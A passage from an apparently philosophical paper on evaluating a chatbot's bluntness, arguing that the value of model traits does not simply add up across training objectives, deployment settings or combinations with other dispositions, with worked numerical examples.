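The right test depends on the purpose. Behaviour is enough for estimating how often users will get a blunt reply, but the mechanism matters for making the model gentler by steering it. The model's reasons for being blunt are the best guide to whether its bluntness will do good in untested situations, because they determine when it will be blunt.

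If we define the trait by the reasons behind it, its value no longer seems to change. The developer approved of bluntness that depends on what would help the user, and the retrained model does not have that trait. This is close to Schwarz's way of saving additivity and has a similar drawback. Attention to users' interests is now part of the definition, so we learn much less about bluntness from the claim that the trait is good.

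### Adding effects and adding values

Causal additivity and evaluative additivity can each fail without the other. Causal additivity fails when training objectives interact in producing a behaviour, and evaluative additivity fails when the value of several traits together differs from the sum of their separate values, whatever caused the traits.

Evaluative additivity can fail on its own. Suppose one objective raises the rate of blunt replies from 10% to 80%, and another cuts the share of replies that take account of users' interests from 90% to 10%. Neither effect depends on the other objective, so the developer can predict both rates from separate training runs. For simplicity, a model with a high rate counts as having the trait, and one with a low rate counts as lacking it. The attentive, gentle model is worth 4 in the earlier table. The bluntness objective alone adds 2 points to that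 value and the other objective alone subtracts 2, so adding the changes predicts a value of 4 for the model trained on both. Its actual value is 0, because it is blunt without regard to what would help.

Causal additivity can fail on its own. Suppose an evaluator deducts one point for every factual error, whatever else the model does, so the values of the errors add up by definition. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can increase errors, and another objective could make this worse. To use invented numbers, suppose warmth training alone adds 2 errors per 100 answers, training for short answers alone adds 1, and the two together add 10. The evaluator can still score the final model by counting its errors, but would have predicted only 3 extra errors per 100 answers from the separate runs.

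Even after checking that the objectives don't interact, an evaluator therefore can't safely add up their benefits. The evaluator also has to judge the traits in combination.

### Changes in the model and changes in its use

The value of a trait can change when the model's other dispositions change, as happened with the chatbot when further training removed its attention to users' interests. It can also change when people use the same model, with the same weights, in a new setting. A blunt comment on a programming mistake may save a software team hours of work, but the same tone on a crisis helpline could do serious harm.

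A new system prompt counts as a change of setting because it leaves the weights as they were, although it can change behaviour as much as training can. Distinguishing a change of setting from a change in the weights helps a developer choose a remedy. If the setting is the problem, the developer can restrict where people use the model or write different instructions for the helpline. If the model no longer attends to users' interests, new instructions may only cover the situations that someone thought to mention.

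A model and its users often change together, for example when a company retrains the model and then offers it to a wider public. If complaints about bluntness rise, the company could test both the old and new models with both the original and new users. Testing the old model only with the original users and the new model only with the new users would not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the change in users.

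The two kinds of change can also interact. A model that attends to users' interests should become gentler on its own when it is used on a crisis helpline, so its bluntness does less harm there. If the model stopped attending to those interests, programmers might not notice, because they mostly benefit from blunt replies anyway. The change might become obvious only when the company offers the model to other people.

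### What an evaluator can still compare

Despite these arguments, an evaluator can still compare how often two models are blunt. They can also compare whole models in a stated setting, such as whether users who ask for feedback are better off with the old model or the new one, without working out how much each trait contributes. The result depends on the prompts and users in the test.

An evaluator can also judge what a trait adds to a particular model by comparing that model with a version as similar as possible except for the trait. In the earlier table, bluntness is worth 2 points in the attentive model. Coupling may make such a version hard to train. If the gentler version is also less accurate, the comparison measures the combined value of both differences.

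Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know which kind of model they have. Brown considers a similar problem, in which someone must decide whether to give a person a benefit without knowing whether the person is virtuous. He argues that the decision may depend on which mistake would be greater, making a virtuous person unhappy or a vicious person happy. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a retrained chatbot still attends to users' interests. The expected benefit of keeping it blunt is

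$$2p-2(1-p)=4p-2.$$

Bluntness is then worth keeping if $p$ is above 0.5. If bluntness without attention did 6 points of harm instead of 2, the expected benefit would be $8p-6$, and $p$ would have to be above 0.75. At a probability of 0.7, the developer should keep the bluntness in the first case and remove it in the second, although its benefit in an attentive model is the same in both. Checking whether the model still attends to users' interests could therefore be more useful than measuring its bluntness again.

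To claim more about bluntness in general, evaluators would have to test it in models with different dispositions and in several settings. If bluntness helped users in every combination tested, evaluators could reasonably expect it to help in similar ones. If it helped in some and hurt in others, they could report where it helped and where it hurt, as in "blunt feedback helped users who could still revise their work, in models that took this into account".
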